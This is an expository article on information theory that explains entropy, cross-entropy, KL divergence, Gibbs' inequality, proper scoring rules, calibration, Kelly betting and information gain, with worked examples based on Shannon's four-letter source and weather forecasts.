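# Cross-entropy, KL divergence, minimum cross-entropy updating and maximum likelihood estimation

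## What do entropy and cross-entropy measure?

Cross-entropy measures how well a probabilistic model predicts outcomes. It comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes under the model, where an outcome is more surprising the lower the probability the model assigned to it. Some of this surprise is unavoidable because the outcomes are random. The rest comes from errors in the model, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence.

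Two common procedures minimize a KL divergence. In maximum likelihood estimation, a statistician starts from data and picks the model that makes those data most probable. Most classifiers and language models learn this way. In minimum cross-entropy updating, someone starts with a set of probabilities, learns a new constraint on them, and moves to the nearest set that satisfies it. The two procedures are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike and their terminology is similar.

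### Probability, averages and Bayes' rule

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. The average of a quantity under a distribution is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. A ticket that pays $8 with probability 1/8, and otherwise nothing, pays $1 on average. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number, so log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ (1/8) = −3. Logarithms turn products into sums, since log(ab) = log a + log b.

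The distribution of the outcomes is often unknown, and there are several candidates. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the observed data. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they assign to the candidates before seeing the data, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's posterior probability is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates.

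Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, with a prior of 1/2 on each. After one head, the likelihoods are 1/2 and 1, so the posterior is 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the double-headed one. A single tail would reduce the probability of the double-headed coin to zero, and no number of later heads could raise it again.

### Why surprise is a logarithm

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million event has about 20 bits.

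Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the surprises of independent events add. The probability of throwing heads with a coin and a six with a die is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. It seems reasonable that the surprise of the pair should be the sum of the separate surprises, since neither event affects the other. With the logarithm, the coin's 1 bit and the die's 2.585 bits add up to 3.585 bits, which is log₂ 12. Among continuous functions, only multiples of the logarithm turn products into sums, so requiring surprises to add leaves only the unit to choose.

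Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defended the logarithm as a measure of information on practical grounds and credited the idea to an earlier engineer, Ralph Hartley. Adding one relay, a switch with two positions, to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states and adds exactly 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. The logarithm also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Base 2 gives the unit called the bit, a word that Shannon attributed to J. W. Tukey. Base e (about 2.718) gives "natural units", now called nats, which Shannon thought useful for calculations involving calculus. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

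Additivity is a choice, however. We could instead measure surprise by 1/p, and the surprises of independent events would multiply. A better reason for using the logarithm comes from counting the binary digits needed to send a message.

### How a code length belongs to a model

A binary code gives each symbol its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. If a sender writes codewords one after another with no gaps, the receiver has to work out where each one ends. This is not always possible with the codewords 0, 10 and 01, because 010 could be 0 followed by 10, or 01 followed by 0. A prefix code avoids this problem because no codeword is the beginning of another. With the prefix code 0, 10 and 11, the receiver can read from left to right and know at once when a codeword is complete.

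The price of this property is that short codewords are scarce. Once 0 is a codeword, every other codeword must begin with 1. The Kraft inequality gives the exact budget. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for symbol x, then in any prefix code

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1,

and for any whole-number lengths that satisfy this inequality there is a prefix code that has them.

Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, proves the first half with coin flips. A fair coin is flipped repeatedly, and each flip is recorded as 0 or 1, until the digits spell a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L), because no shorter codeword forms the beginning of it. The sequence can stop at only one codeword, so these chances add up to at most one.

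For the other half, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) cuts adjacent pieces of length 2^(−L) off the interval from 0 to 1, starting at the left end with the longest. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, the pieces start at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Each codeword is the first L binary digits after the point in its piece's starting position, which gives 0, 10, 110 and 111. Shannon used nearly the same construction in 1948, with running totals of the probabilities as the starting points.

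Let q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), so that L(x) = −log₂ q(x). By the Kraft inequality, these values sum to at most one, so they can be treated as probabilities. If they sum to less than one, the missing probability is assigned to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Every prefix code therefore implies a probability model. Conversely, any model q yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ q(x), rounded up to whole digits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this correspondence its most important observation. Under this correspondence, surprisal is the number of binary digits that a code built for q uses for x.

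Rounding codeword lengths up to whole digits matters for single symbols but hardly at all for long messages. If a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, the surprisals are 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 for tails, an average of 0.47 bits a toss, but a separate codeword for each toss needs at least one digit. Encoding the tosses in pairs, with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for HH, HT, TH and TT, brings the average down to 0.645 digits a toss. With one code for a whole sequence of tosses, rounding adds at most one digit to the entire message, so the tutorial drops the whole-number requirement. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same equivalence between code length and probability to turn a measure of complexity into a prior that gives shorter descriptions higher probability.

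A sender can use the code that belongs to q without believing that the symbols follow q. An engineer may choose it for convenience, with no idea what distribution the symbols follow. That choice can make messages longer on average than they need to be.

### A source with four symbols

Shannon analyzed a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8). The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Because these are whole numbers, a code can give each letter a codeword whose length equals its surprisal. The table compares that code with one for a uniform model, which gives every letter probability 1/4, and one for a model that reverses the probabilities to (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2).

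| Letter | True probability | Code for the true model | Code for the uniform model | Code for the backwards model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 | 110 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 | 111 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 | 0 |
| Average bits per letter | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |

The average for the matching code is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the source, the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from p and scored by p itself:

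H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

The averages in the other two columns are cross-entropies. The letters still arrive with the frequencies in p, but the code lengths come from a different model q:

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Cross-entropy is an average taken under the distribution written before the comma, of scores given by the one after it, so swapping them changes the answer. If the letters were in fact uniform and the engineer used the code built for p, the average length would be ¼(1 + 2 + 3 + 3) = 2.25 bits per letter rather than 2. In nats, the entropy of Shannon's source is 1.213 and its cross-entropy under the uniform model is 1.386.

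The uniform model wastes an average of a quarter of a bit per letter, and the backwards model wastes seven eighths. Giving every letter the same probability is therefore much better here than giving the rare letters high probabilities and the common ones low probabilities. No model has a lower cross-entropy than p itself, a general result called Gibbs' inequality.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. It is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for n possible outcomes it reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. Shannon also showed that the formula follows, up to the choice of unit, from three requirements:

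- the measure changes continuously with the probabilities;
- for equally likely outcomes, it rises with their number;
- splitting one choice into two successive choices leaves the total the same, provided that the later choice counts only as often as it arises.

As an example of the last requirement, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.459 bits. One can make the same choice by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and, half the time, choosing between the second and third options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.918 bits). The total entropy is the same, since 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459.

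Shannon attached little weight to this derivation, and wrote that the "real justification" of the definitions would lie in their implications. The main one is a limit on compression. No code can use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source, and codes for long blocks can come arbitrarily close to it. Shannon argued by counting the likely messages. A thousand letters from the four-letter source can form 2^2000 different messages, but nearly all the probability falls on roughly 2^1750 of them, each about equally likely. Giving each of these its own number takes about 1,750 binary digits per message.

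In real text, unlike in the four-letter source, the probability of a letter depends on the letters before it. After a Q, for example, a U is nearly certain. The surprisal of a text is therefore the sum of the surprisals of its letters, each calculated given the letters before it. Shannon proved that the average uncertainty about the next letter never rises as one takes more of the preceding letters into account, and that it converges to the entropy of the source. Counting structure over stretches of up to about eight letters, Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, meaning that its entropy is about half the maximum for its alphabet.

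The formula for H(p,q) requires p, which nobody has in practice, but one can estimate H(p,q) from a sample. By the law of large numbers, the average of −log q(x) over many independent draws from p approaches H(p,q), so one can score a model on data without knowing p. For instance, the message ABACABAD, which has each letter in exactly its expected proportion, takes 14 digits in the code for the true model, 16 in the uniform code and 21 in the backwards one.

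Those lengths also determine likelihoods. A message that takes 14 digits under a model has probability 2^(−14) under it, so each digit a model saves relative to another doubles the odds in its favor. ABACABAD takes 14 digits under the true model and 16 under the uniform model, so it is four times as probable under the true model. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the true model a posterior probability of 4/5.

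### When the model rules out something that happens

An outcome to which the model gives probability zero has infinite surprisal. In coding terms, it has no codeword, so the sender cannot transmit it. If such an outcome has any real chance of occurring, the cross-entropy is infinite, however good the model is elsewhere. An outcome that never occurs adds nothing to the average, even if its surprisal is infinite. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) adopts the usual convention that zero times infinity counts as zero.

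A finite sample can hide the problem. Suppose a model of the four-letter source gives the probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), so that D is impossible. About 26% of ten-letter messages contain no D. On those messages the faulty model averages 1.43 bits a letter, and the true model 1.57. The faulty model looks better because it puts no probability on a letter that did not appear, but the first D makes its score infinite. This is a good reason to keep every probability above zero when comparing models by cross-entropy. Even a probability of one millionth for D would replace the infinite penalty with about 20 bits for each D, which adds about 2.5 bits a letter on average. The score would still be bad, but it could be compared with others.

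### Lengths, weights and other continuous quantities

A quantity such as length can take any value in a range, and the probability of any single exact value is zero. Statisticians therefore describe it with a density, which gives probability per unit of length, and replace the sum in the definitions with an integral. Most of the theory carries over, but unlike in the discrete case, entropy and cross-entropy can be negative, and their values depend on the units of measurement.

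If a rod's length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.25 metres, the probability density is 4 per metre, because 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the entropy is −log₂ 4 = −2 bits. In centimetres, the density for the same rod is 1/25 per centimetre and the entropy is log₂ 25, about 4.64 bits. A model that spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.5 metres has a cross-entropy of −1 bit in metres and about 5.64 bits in centimetres.

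A message can't have a negative number of binary digits, and no finite message could report the rod's exact length. The final instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) handles the continuous case by dividing the range into many small regions and treating each as a separate outcome. Reporting the rod's length to the nearest millimetre means choosing among 250 regions, which takes log₂ 250, or 7.97 bits. That equals the −2 bits from the density plus log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits, for the thousand millimetres in a metre. The entropy of a density is therefore the number of bits needed to report a value to a precision of one unit, and it is negative if the whole range is small compared with that unit.

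Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Differential entropy* lists both failings, and Chodrow treats them as a reason to build the theory on KL divergence instead. Chodrow's example is poor, though, because it describes a single bell curve by its variance and then by its standard deviation, which changes neither the density nor the entropy. The entropy changes when the outcome itself is measured on a different scale. Chodrow's conclusion still holds, since the cross-entropy of the rod model is 1 bit higher than the entropy in both metres and centimetres. A cross-entropy for continuous data therefore means little by itself, but is useful for comparing two models on the same data in the same units.

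### Kerridge's "inaccuracy"

Shannon's entropy involves one distribution. In 1961, the statistician D. F. Kerridge named the two-distribution version "inaccuracy". Kerridge considered an experimenter who states probabilities for the outcomes of an experiment. *Inaccuracy and divergence measures based on survival extropy* (2024) explains that these probabilities can be wrong because the experimenter has too little information or because some of the information is incorrect. Kerridge's formula, −∫ f(x) log g(x) dx, averages −log g(x) over the actual density f, where g is the stated density. It equals the entropy when f and g are the same.

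The four-letter example includes both kinds of error. The uniform model lacks information, which adds 0.25 bits per letter, and the backwards model has false information, which adds 0.875. But the formula gives only a total, so a high score does not show which kind of error caused it.

Statisticians still use Kerridge's term, "inaccuracy". *Dispersion indices based on Kerridge inaccuracy and Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2021) gives "cross entropy" as another name for the same quantity, and *Record Values Based Inaccuracy Measures with an Application to Testing Symmetry* (2026) presents inaccuracy as a generalisation of Shannon's entropy. Machine learning settled on "cross-entropy", which can be confusing because some older authors use that word for KL divergence. The name "minimum cross-entropy updating" comes from this older usage. Shannon used "relative entropy" for the ratio of a source's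 entropy to the largest value possible with the same symbols, which is 7/8 for the four-letter source, but the term is now another name for KL divergence.

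## Why is cross-entropy lowest when the model matches the data?

Both wrong models of the four-letter source had a higher cross-entropy than the true one, as Gibbs' inequality requires. If outcomes follow p, then for any model q

H(p,q) ≥ H(p),

and the two sides are equal only when q = p. The result takes its name from J. Willard Gibbs, the American physicist who wrote *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902).

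### Proving Gibbs' inequality

The usual proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. The line x − 1 touches the curve ln x at x = 1. The line has slope 1 and the curve has slope 1/x, so the curve is steeper than the line to the left of that point and flatter to the right, which puts it below the line on both sides.

Outcomes with probability zero need some care. If p(x) = 0, the outcome adds nothing to either H(p) or H(p,q), so the sums below run only over outcomes with p(x) > 0. If q gives probability zero to one of these, H(p,q) is infinite and the inequality holds at once. Otherwise every ratio q(x)/p(x) is positive, and

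H(p) − H(p,q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]
≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1]
= Σ q(x) − Σ p(x)
≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p(x) add up to one and the q(x) add up to at most one, since q may assign some probability to outcomes that the sums leave out. If H(p,q) = H(p), the first ≤ must be an equality, which requires q(x) = p(x) wherever p(x) > 0. Those probabilities already add up to one, so q is zero for every other outcome, and q = p.

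For the uniform model of the four-letter source, the ratios are 1/2, 1, 2 and 2. Their logarithms average −0.173 nats under p, so the model's cross-entropy exceeds the source's entropy by 0.173 nats, or a quarter of a bit, per letter.

Lecture notes from Ben-Gurion University use Jensen's inequality instead. For a curve that bends downwards, such as the logarithm, the average of the logs is at most the log of the average. Therefore

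Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ ln Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] = ln Σ q(x) ≤ ln 1 = 0.

The idea behind Chodrow's calculus method explains more clearly than either proof why the minimum falls where it does. Suppose we move a tiny amount ε of probability from outcome a to outcome b in the model. The cross-entropy changes by about ε[p(a)/q(a) − p(b)/q(b)], so it falls if the model underrates b by a larger factor than a. At the minimum, no such move can lower the cross-entropy, so p/q must be the same for every outcome. Since p and q both add up to one, that ratio must be one.

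The inequality also explains why entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Under a uniform model of n outcomes, every surprisal is log n, so the cross-entropy is log n for any p. H(p) therefore cannot exceed log n, as Strimmer Lab's *Maximum entropy* points out.

### A floor from the data and an excess from the model

The KL divergence is the gap between the two sides of Gibbs' inequality:

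D(p‖q) = H(p,q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Rearranging gives

H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first term, entropy, is the minimum possible cross-entropy and depends only on the data. The second, KL divergence, depends on how far the model is from the data. For the four-letter source, entropy is the average length of the matching code, and KL divergence is the extra average length when the code is built for a wrong model. Because the choice of model does not affect entropy, the q that minimizes cross-entropy also minimizes KL divergence.

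Matching the model to the data minimizes cross-entropy only when the data distribution p is fixed. Suppose the model q is fixed at (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) and the source p can change. A source that emits only A has a cross-entropy of 1 bit under this model, less than the 1.75 bits of the source that matches it. Its KL divergence is also 1 bit, while the matching source's is zero. Minimum cross-entropy updating varies p, and despite its name it minimizes D(p‖q), not H(p,q).

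In practice, we can measure cross-entropy but can't separate it into the entropy of the data and the KL divergence. A cross-entropy of 2 bits per letter could come from a perfect model of a uniform source or a poor model of Shannon's. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a partial check that compares a language model's cross-entropy on real text with the entropy of the text it generates. These are equal if q = p. The backwards model fails the check, with an entropy of 1.75 bits and a cross-entropy of 2.625 bits. The uniform model passes, with 2 bits for both, even though it is wrong.

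The minimum cross-entropy also depends on the model's inputs. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the decomposition into entropy and KL divergence for models that predict an outcome from some input, with both terms averaged over the inputs. Suppose it rains on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The best forecast without a barometer is 50% every day, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit per day. A forecaster with a barometer can say 90% on low-pressure days and 10% on high-pressure days, which lowers the minimum to 0.469 bits.

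*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how meteorologists use this to split a score into three parts. A forecaster who has the barometer but exaggerates, saying 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, gets an average score of 0.677 bits. This is 1 bit for the uncertainty of the weather, minus 0.531 for the information in the barometer, plus 0.208 for the exaggeration.

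### Why honest forecasts score best

Let p be the probability distribution a forecaster believes and q the one they report. If their penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they reported for the actual outcome, their expected penalty is H(p,q). By Gibbs' inequality, this is lowest when they report exactly what they believe.

The table shows this for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain. The log penalties are in bits. The last two columns give the averages for two other penalties: the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), and a linear penalty of one minus the probability given to the actual outcome.

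| Reported chance of rain | Log penalty if it rains | Log penalty if it stays dry | Average log penalty | Average squared error | Average linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.881 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3.322 | 1.103 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

If it rains, which is likely, a forecast of 90% has the lowest log penalty. But its penalty on a dry day is 3.322 bits, which is large enough to make this exaggerated forecast worse on average than a forecast of 50%.

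Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report does better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The log penalty is strictly proper. The linear penalty isn't proper. If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, the average linear penalty for reporting r is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, so the forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by claiming to be certain of rain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the linear score for this reason, despite its intuitive appeal. Counting how often the outcome rated more likely happens is proper but not strictly proper, because in this example every report above 50% does equally well.

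Squared error is strictly proper. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, and it is now called the Brier score. In the rain example its average is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is again a minimum plus an excess. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) defines an entropy and a divergence in this way for every proper score.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores. For a yes-or-no event, any smooth curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends strictly downwards defines one. If a forecaster reports probability r, the penalty is the height of the curve's tangent at r, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. The average penalty for someone who believes p is then the tangent's height at p. The tangent lies above the curve except where they touch, so the lowest average is the curve's height at p, reached only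 when r = p. The curve p(1 − p) produces squared error, and the entropy curve produces the log penalty.

The choice between squared error and the log penalty matters when forecasts are imperfect. In the table, the 50% and 90% reports tie under squared error, but the 50% report does better under the log penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

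### What singles out the logarithm

Gibbs' inequality shows that forecasters minimize their expected log penalty by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, but many other penalties also have this property. The log penalty is special because it is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened.

Suppose two forecasters both give outcome A a probability of 0.6. One gives B and C probabilities of 0.4 and 0, and the other gives them 0.2 each. If A happens, both have a log penalty of 0.737 bits. The Brier score for several outcomes adds the squared errors for A, B and C, so it is 0.32 for the first forecaster and 0.24 for the second.

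With three or more outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only proper score that is local. Dawid and colleagues give the exact form as a(x) − λ ln q(x), where λ is positive and a(x) may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast. The reason is fairly simple if the penalty is a smooth function s(u) of the probability u given to what happened:

1. If the honest report is best, moving a tiny amount of reported probability from outcome a to outcome b must leave the average penalty unchanged, to a first approximation.
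2. This requires u·s′(u), where s′ is the slope of s, to have the same value at u = p(a) and u = p(b).
3. With at least three outcomes, p(a) and p(b) can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one, so u·s′(u) must be constant.
4. Calling the constant −λ gives s′(u) = −λ/u, and so s(u) = −λ ln u plus a constant.

With two outcomes, p(b) is always 1 − p(a), so u·s′(u) only has to have the same value at u and 1 − u. Squared error meets this condition because its penalty, (1 − u)², gives u·s′(u) = −2u(1 − u). *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) shows that the uniqueness result holds without assuming that s is smooth.

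Researchers disagree about whether a score should be local. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) argued that only the probability a scientist gives to the neighborhood of the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, and some atmospheric scientists prefer scores that give credit for near misses. The case for such credit is good when outcomes have a natural order. If the temperature is 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 20 is usually more useful than one concentrated on 35, even if both gave 21 the same probability. The case for locality is stronger when the aim is to measure code length or likelihood, since both depend only on the probability of what was observed.

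Locality also makes the log score practical for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10^45 possible texts of ten units. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a Brier score for whole texts would need the probabilities of all of them, while the log score needs only the probability of the observed text. They applied the Brier score to each unit separately instead, and reported that models trained this way produced better translations and summaries.

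Shao and colleagues also cite the criticism that the log penalty has no upper limit, but a bounded penalty can be too weak. In one of their examples, the target gives one label a probability of 0.901 and 99 others 0.001 each. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 has an infinite log penalty. Its average Brier score, which they write so that higher is better, is 0.802, only slightly below the 0.812 for a model that matches the target.

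### What Gibbs' inequality leaves open

Gibbs' inequality applies to all possible models and uses averages over the true distribution p. In practice, people choose from a limited family of models, which may not contain p. They also score models on a finite sample, where the best-scoring model matches the observed frequencies. If a fair coin lands heads three times in four tosses, that model assigns heads a probability of 75%.

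A limited family can also make the predictions poorly calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimizes log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the probability that a case belongs to class 1. In the example, half the cases belong to each class, and x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. Where the two ranges overlap, the true probability of class 1 is 50%, but the best-fitting curve gives about 79% at x = 0.9.

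The curve's cross-entropy is about 0.61 bits, compared with a floor of 0.5. The same family includes predicting 50% everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore does not select the calibrated predictor.

Finally, training may not find the best model even within the family. Neural network training generally finds only an approximate local minimum, a point that small adjustments do not improve much. Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration does not require the global minimum. Under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs would lower the average loss. For example, if events given a 40% probability happen half the time, changing every 40% to 50% lowers the loss. A large network could make this correction with a few extra layers, so they think it plausible that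 thorough training removes most of these errors. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for language models.

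## What does KL divergence say about the cost of changing a model?

Suppose an engineer builds a code for four equally likely letters, and the probabilities then change to Shannon's (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8). As in the earlier comparison, keeping the old code wastes D(new‖old) = 0.25 bits per letter. The new distribution comes first because the letters now follow it, and the old one comes second because it determines the code lengths.

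KL divergence measures the extra bits per letter that result from keeping the old code, which is 0.25 here. It doesn't include the bits needed to switch to a new code. If sending the receiver a new codebook takes 1,000 bits, the new code has to be used for 4,000 letters to save that many.

### Evidence and betting

A statistician who doesn't know whether the source has changed can compare the likelihoods of the two distributions. Each letter x multiplies the odds in favor of the new distribution p over the old one q by p(x)/q(x), which is log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] bits of evidence. A provides +1 bit, B provides 0, and C and D provide −1 each. If the source has changed, the average is ½ − ⅛ − ⅛ = 0.25 bits per letter, which is again D(new‖old). Forty letters then provide 10 bits on average, enough to multiply the odds by about 1,000, although a quarter of the letters favor the old distribution.

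Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, introduced D(p‖q) as the average information per observation for telling two hypotheses apart. They used "divergence" for the sum D(p‖q) + D(q‖p), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys had already studied, but the name later came to mean D(p‖q) alone. D(p‖q) is the average evidence for p when p is true, and D(q‖p) is the average evidence for q when q is true. For Shannon's source and the uniform distribution, both happen to be 0.25 bits.

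KL divergence also measures how fast a well-informed gambler's money can grow. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. Suppose a bookmaker still thinks the four letters are equally likely, returns $4 for every dollar bet on the correct letter, and takes no cut. The gambler knows the new probabilities and divides all their money among the letters in those proportions. An A doubles the money, a B leaves it unchanged, and a C or D halves it. The base-2 logarithm of the gambler's money rises by an average of 0.25 per letter, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 19% per letter.

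The message ABACABAD turns the gambler's $1 into $4, and it is also four times as likely under the true model as under the uniform one. Betting a fraction p(x) of the money on each outcome x at odds of 1/q(x) always multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio of the outcomes.

If the gambler bets according to some other distribution b, the growth rate is

Σ p(x) log [b(x)/q(x)] = D(p‖q) − D(p‖b).

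The gambler therefore makes money in the long run only if b is closer to the truth than the bookmaker's odds. Someone who bets on the backwards model, (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2), has a growth rate of 0.25 − 0.875 = −0.625 bits per letter, and loses about 35% a round. The best choice is b = p, by Gibbs' inequality. Kelly pointed out that, surprisingly, the gambler therefore ignores the posted odds when placing bets.

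Betting everything on A would double the gambler's expected capital each round, but the first B, C or D would leave them with nothing. Kelly chose to maximize the growth rate because the logarithms of successive returns add, so the law of large numbers applies to them. This argument assumes that the gambler can reinvest their winnings. In one of Kelly's examples, a gambler's spouse allows a bet of one dollar a week and no reinvestment. That gambler should maximize expected winnings, and KL divergence no longer measures the value of knowing the probabilities. The formula also fails if the bookmaker takes a cut.

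### Information gained from evidence

When someone updates by Bayes' rule, D(posterior‖prior) is their information gain. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, with a prior of 1/2 on each. One head changes the probabilities to 1/3 for fair and 2/3 for double-headed, a gain of 0.082 bits. A tail shows that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. Before the toss, the probability of a head is 3/4, so the expected gain is ¾ × 0.082 + ¼ × 1 = 0.311 bits.

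KL divergence seems to measure learning better than the fall in entropy does, because evidence can make someone less certain. Suppose the prior probability that the coin is double-headed is only 10%, and it lands heads three times. The posterior is 8/17, or 47%, and the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 0.998. Judged by entropy, the observer has lost about half a bit of information. The KL divergence from prior to posterior is 0.646 bits, which better fits the fact that the observer has learned that a nearly dismissed possibility is about as likely as not.

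Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, cite an argument that this quantity, which they call "cross-entropy", measures the information needed to change a prior into a posterior. A uniqueness theorem supports the argument. Hobson and Cheng (1973), in *A Comparison of the Shannon and Kullback Information Measures*, list five properties that a measure of information gain should have:

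- it changes continuously with the probabilities;
- it does not depend on how one labels the outcomes;
- it is zero if the distribution stays the same;
- if someone narrows a set of equally likely outcomes to a smaller set of equally likely outcomes, it is larger for a larger starting set and smaller for a larger final set;
- if one divides the outcomes into groups, it is the gain about which group occurs plus the average gain about the outcome within each group.

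Hobson had proved in 1969 that only KL divergence has all five, apart from the choice of unit. The fourth property fits everyday ideas of information well. Narrowing eight equally likely outcomes to two gives log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits, as much information as the answers to two well-chosen yes-or-no questions give. The last property is more debatable, and someone who rejects it can use other measures.

The "information needed" to change a model doesn't depend on how much computing the change takes. A weather service can run a simulation for an hour and end up with the same 70% chance of rain it started with, so the divergence is zero. Reading the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets takes a second and provides about 20 bits.

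KL divergence also doesn't count the parameters that change. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, can change thousands of parameters without changing any of the network's predictions, so the divergence is zero. Changing a coin's only parameter, its probability of heads, from one in a million to 1/2 gives a divergence of about 9 bits.

### Splitting the cost of a joint update

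The grouping property is a case of the chain rule, which applies when a model covers two or more variables. Write p(y|x) for the probability of y given x. Since p(x,y) = p(x)p(y|x), and likewise for q, the logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts:

log [p(x,y)/q(x,y)] = log [p(x)/q(x)] + log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)].

Averaging both sides under p gives

D(p(x,y)‖q(x,y)) = D(p(x)‖q(x)) + Σ p(x) D(p(y|x)‖q(y|x)).

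The cost of a joint update is the cost for the first variable plus the average cost for the second, given the first.

In the earlier weather example, half the days had low pressure, and it rained on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. Suppose the climate changes so that 80% of days have low pressure and it rains on half of the high-pressure days. The change in pressure adds 0.28 bits to the KL divergence. The chance of rain on low-pressure days is the same as before, so it adds nothing. For high-pressure days, the KL divergence between the new and old chances of rain is 0.74 bits. We weight this by the new share of high-pressure days, 20%, rather than the old 50%, because KL divergence is an average over the new distribution. This adds 0.15 bits, for a total of 0.43.

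We can also take the variables in the other order. The overall chance of rain rises from 50% to 82%, which contributes 0.32 bits, and the change in pressure given the rain contributes an average of 0.11 bits. The total is still 0.43 bits, but the share attributed to the rain depends on the order.

If the variables are independent under both distributions, the total divergence is the sum of their individual divergences. Keeping the uniform code for a message of n letters from Shannon's source therefore wastes n/4 bits on average. The chain rule also shows that ignoring a variable never increases the divergence, because the term this removes is never negative.

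### Why the costs of successive updates need not add up

The chain rule splits the divergence of a single update among several variables. The divergences of successive updates need not add up to the divergence between the first and last distributions. If someone changes their mind and then changes it back, each step has a positive divergence, but the divergence between the first and last distributions is zero.

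Hobson and Cheng use a die roll to show when the KL divergences of successive updates add up. Someone starts with six equally likely outcomes and learns that the result is even, which gives a divergence of ln 2 nats. They then learn that it is not a two, leaving four and six, which gives another ln (3/2). The total is ln 3, the same as for going straight from six outcomes to two. Suppose instead that after hearing "even" they replace that information with the weaker statement that the result is two or more. Going straight from the six outcomes to this statement gives only ln (6/5), or 0.18 nats. Going from "even" to this statement gives an infinite divergence, because it restores three and five, which had probability zero.

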